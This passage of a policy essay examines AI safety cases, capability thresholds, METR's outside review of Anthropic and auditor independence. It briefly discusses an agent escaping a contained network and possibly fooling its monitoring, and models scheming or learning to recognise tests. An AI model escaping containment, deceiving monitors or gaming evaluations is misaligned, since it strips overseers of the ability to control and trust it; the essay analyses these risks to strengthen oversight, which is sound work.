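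3. Evidence: inspections of the network, attempts by staff to break out of it, and the share of staged escapes that the monitoring detected.
4. Rebuttal: an agent clever enough to escape might also be clever enough to fool the monitoring.

Suppose the network fails to contain the agent in 1 run in 100, and the monitoring misses 1 escape in 20. If the two failures are unrelated, both will happen in 1 run in 2,000. If the rebuttal is right, the agents that escape may be the same ones that fool the monitoring, and the chance of both could be as high as 1 in 100. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that the two protections fail independently. The monitoring caught the agent in September, but one success is weak evidence that it will catch the next escape.

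In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York draw on safety engineering for aircraft, cars and power stations to criticise how AI researchers have borrowed safety cases. They mainly object that safety cases for AI tend to start when a model is finished and rely on testers having found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. A full safety case for AI would also cover the choice of training data, the training methods, the company's management and what happens after release.

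Feakins and colleagues also find weak arguments in proposed safety cases. One case bases its claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly on test results, with no explanation of why those results would justify it. Without that reasoning, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that a company writes to confirm a decision it has already made. They add that nobody has settled which dangers a case must cover. Some proposals count only disasters that cost billions of dollars or kill thousands of people, which could exclude earlier, smaller signs of the same fault.

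Their alternative is to list the dangers early, reduce each one, record the remaining risk, and name someone to decide whether to accept it. They recommend a British principle under which a company must keep reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. They acknowledge that the usual method of multiplying probability by severity does not work for extinction, because the severity appears to be infinite.

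This would produce better documents, but it doesn't settle who may accept the remaining risk. If a developer's own manager accepts a small chance of catastrophe, most of the people exposed to it have had no say. A public body should decide on risks of that size. As an example of reducing a risk, Feakins and colleagues cite a training method that cut scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1% in research by OpenAI and Apollo Research. A developer who used this figure in a safety case would have to show that the model had not simply learned to recognise the tests.

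### Capability thresholds

A developer can avoid estimating the probability of a catastrophe by deciding in advance what it will do when a model reaches a certain level of ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two such levels. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI will not release it until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

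A single success proves that an AI system can do a task, but a system that fails may still be able to do it. Capability thresholds therefore work better for deciding when to require precautions than for deciding when to waive them.

OpenAI also decides what "sufficient" means. A group of its leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In August 2026 the company admitted that its framework was out of date and began to rewrite it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The new version may well be better, but if a company can change its own threshold as a model approaches it, someone outside the company needs to check the change.

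### What METR saw at Anthropic

In 2026, METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models, carried out an unusually deep outside check of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

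METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main measurement, which combined many test scores, gave a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

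Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason, and publishing the information might worsen the race. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's own conclusions depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

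METR also checked Anthropic's own August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, but of less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up factor of 1.97.

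METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The filing said this judgment was based on what the company expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing makes it possible that METR changed the company's mind, but the filing does not show that it did.

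The episode shows a weakness of numerical thresholds. When estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, nobody can say with confidence whether the true figure is above 2, so whether the precautions apply depends on who bears the burden of proof.

METR's access was still valuable because it could compare the public report with the private one and tell readers that they differed. In May, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. But readers who want to draw their own conclusions have little evidence to use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement by AI less than a year away. Government evaluators with access to the withheld evidence could test that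 forecast without passing the evidence to competitors.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside assessor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

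The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Korbak and Balesni had co-written a 2024 paper on safety cases for models that might scheme.

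Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate confidentiality rule, and the researchers could have broken it while trying to inform an evaluator. Without the investigation's findings or the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have punished a similar breach unrelated to safety. Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators. A law could reduce that problem by stating what staff may tell an approved assessor, so that they know which conversations could get them fired.

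Anthropic did not pay METR, which avoided one conflict of interest. But Anthropic still decided whether to give METR access, and could refuse next time. Auditors paid by the developer have a stronger reason to be lenient. Several bills before Congress require outside checks, and OpenAI supports two California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. The value of such checks will depend heavily on whether a developer can replace an auditor that gives it a bad report.

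*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides experimental evidence on this from another industry. It reports a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than the other factories' auditors to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

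A government could copy most of the Gujarat scheme. Frontier developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign each one an auditor for a fixed term and repeat part of the auditor's work. Rechecking would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second person could measure the same chimney, because few people are qualified to judge a safety case. The public body would therefore need skilled staff of its own. It would also need access to the evidence that a developer may keep out of the published report.
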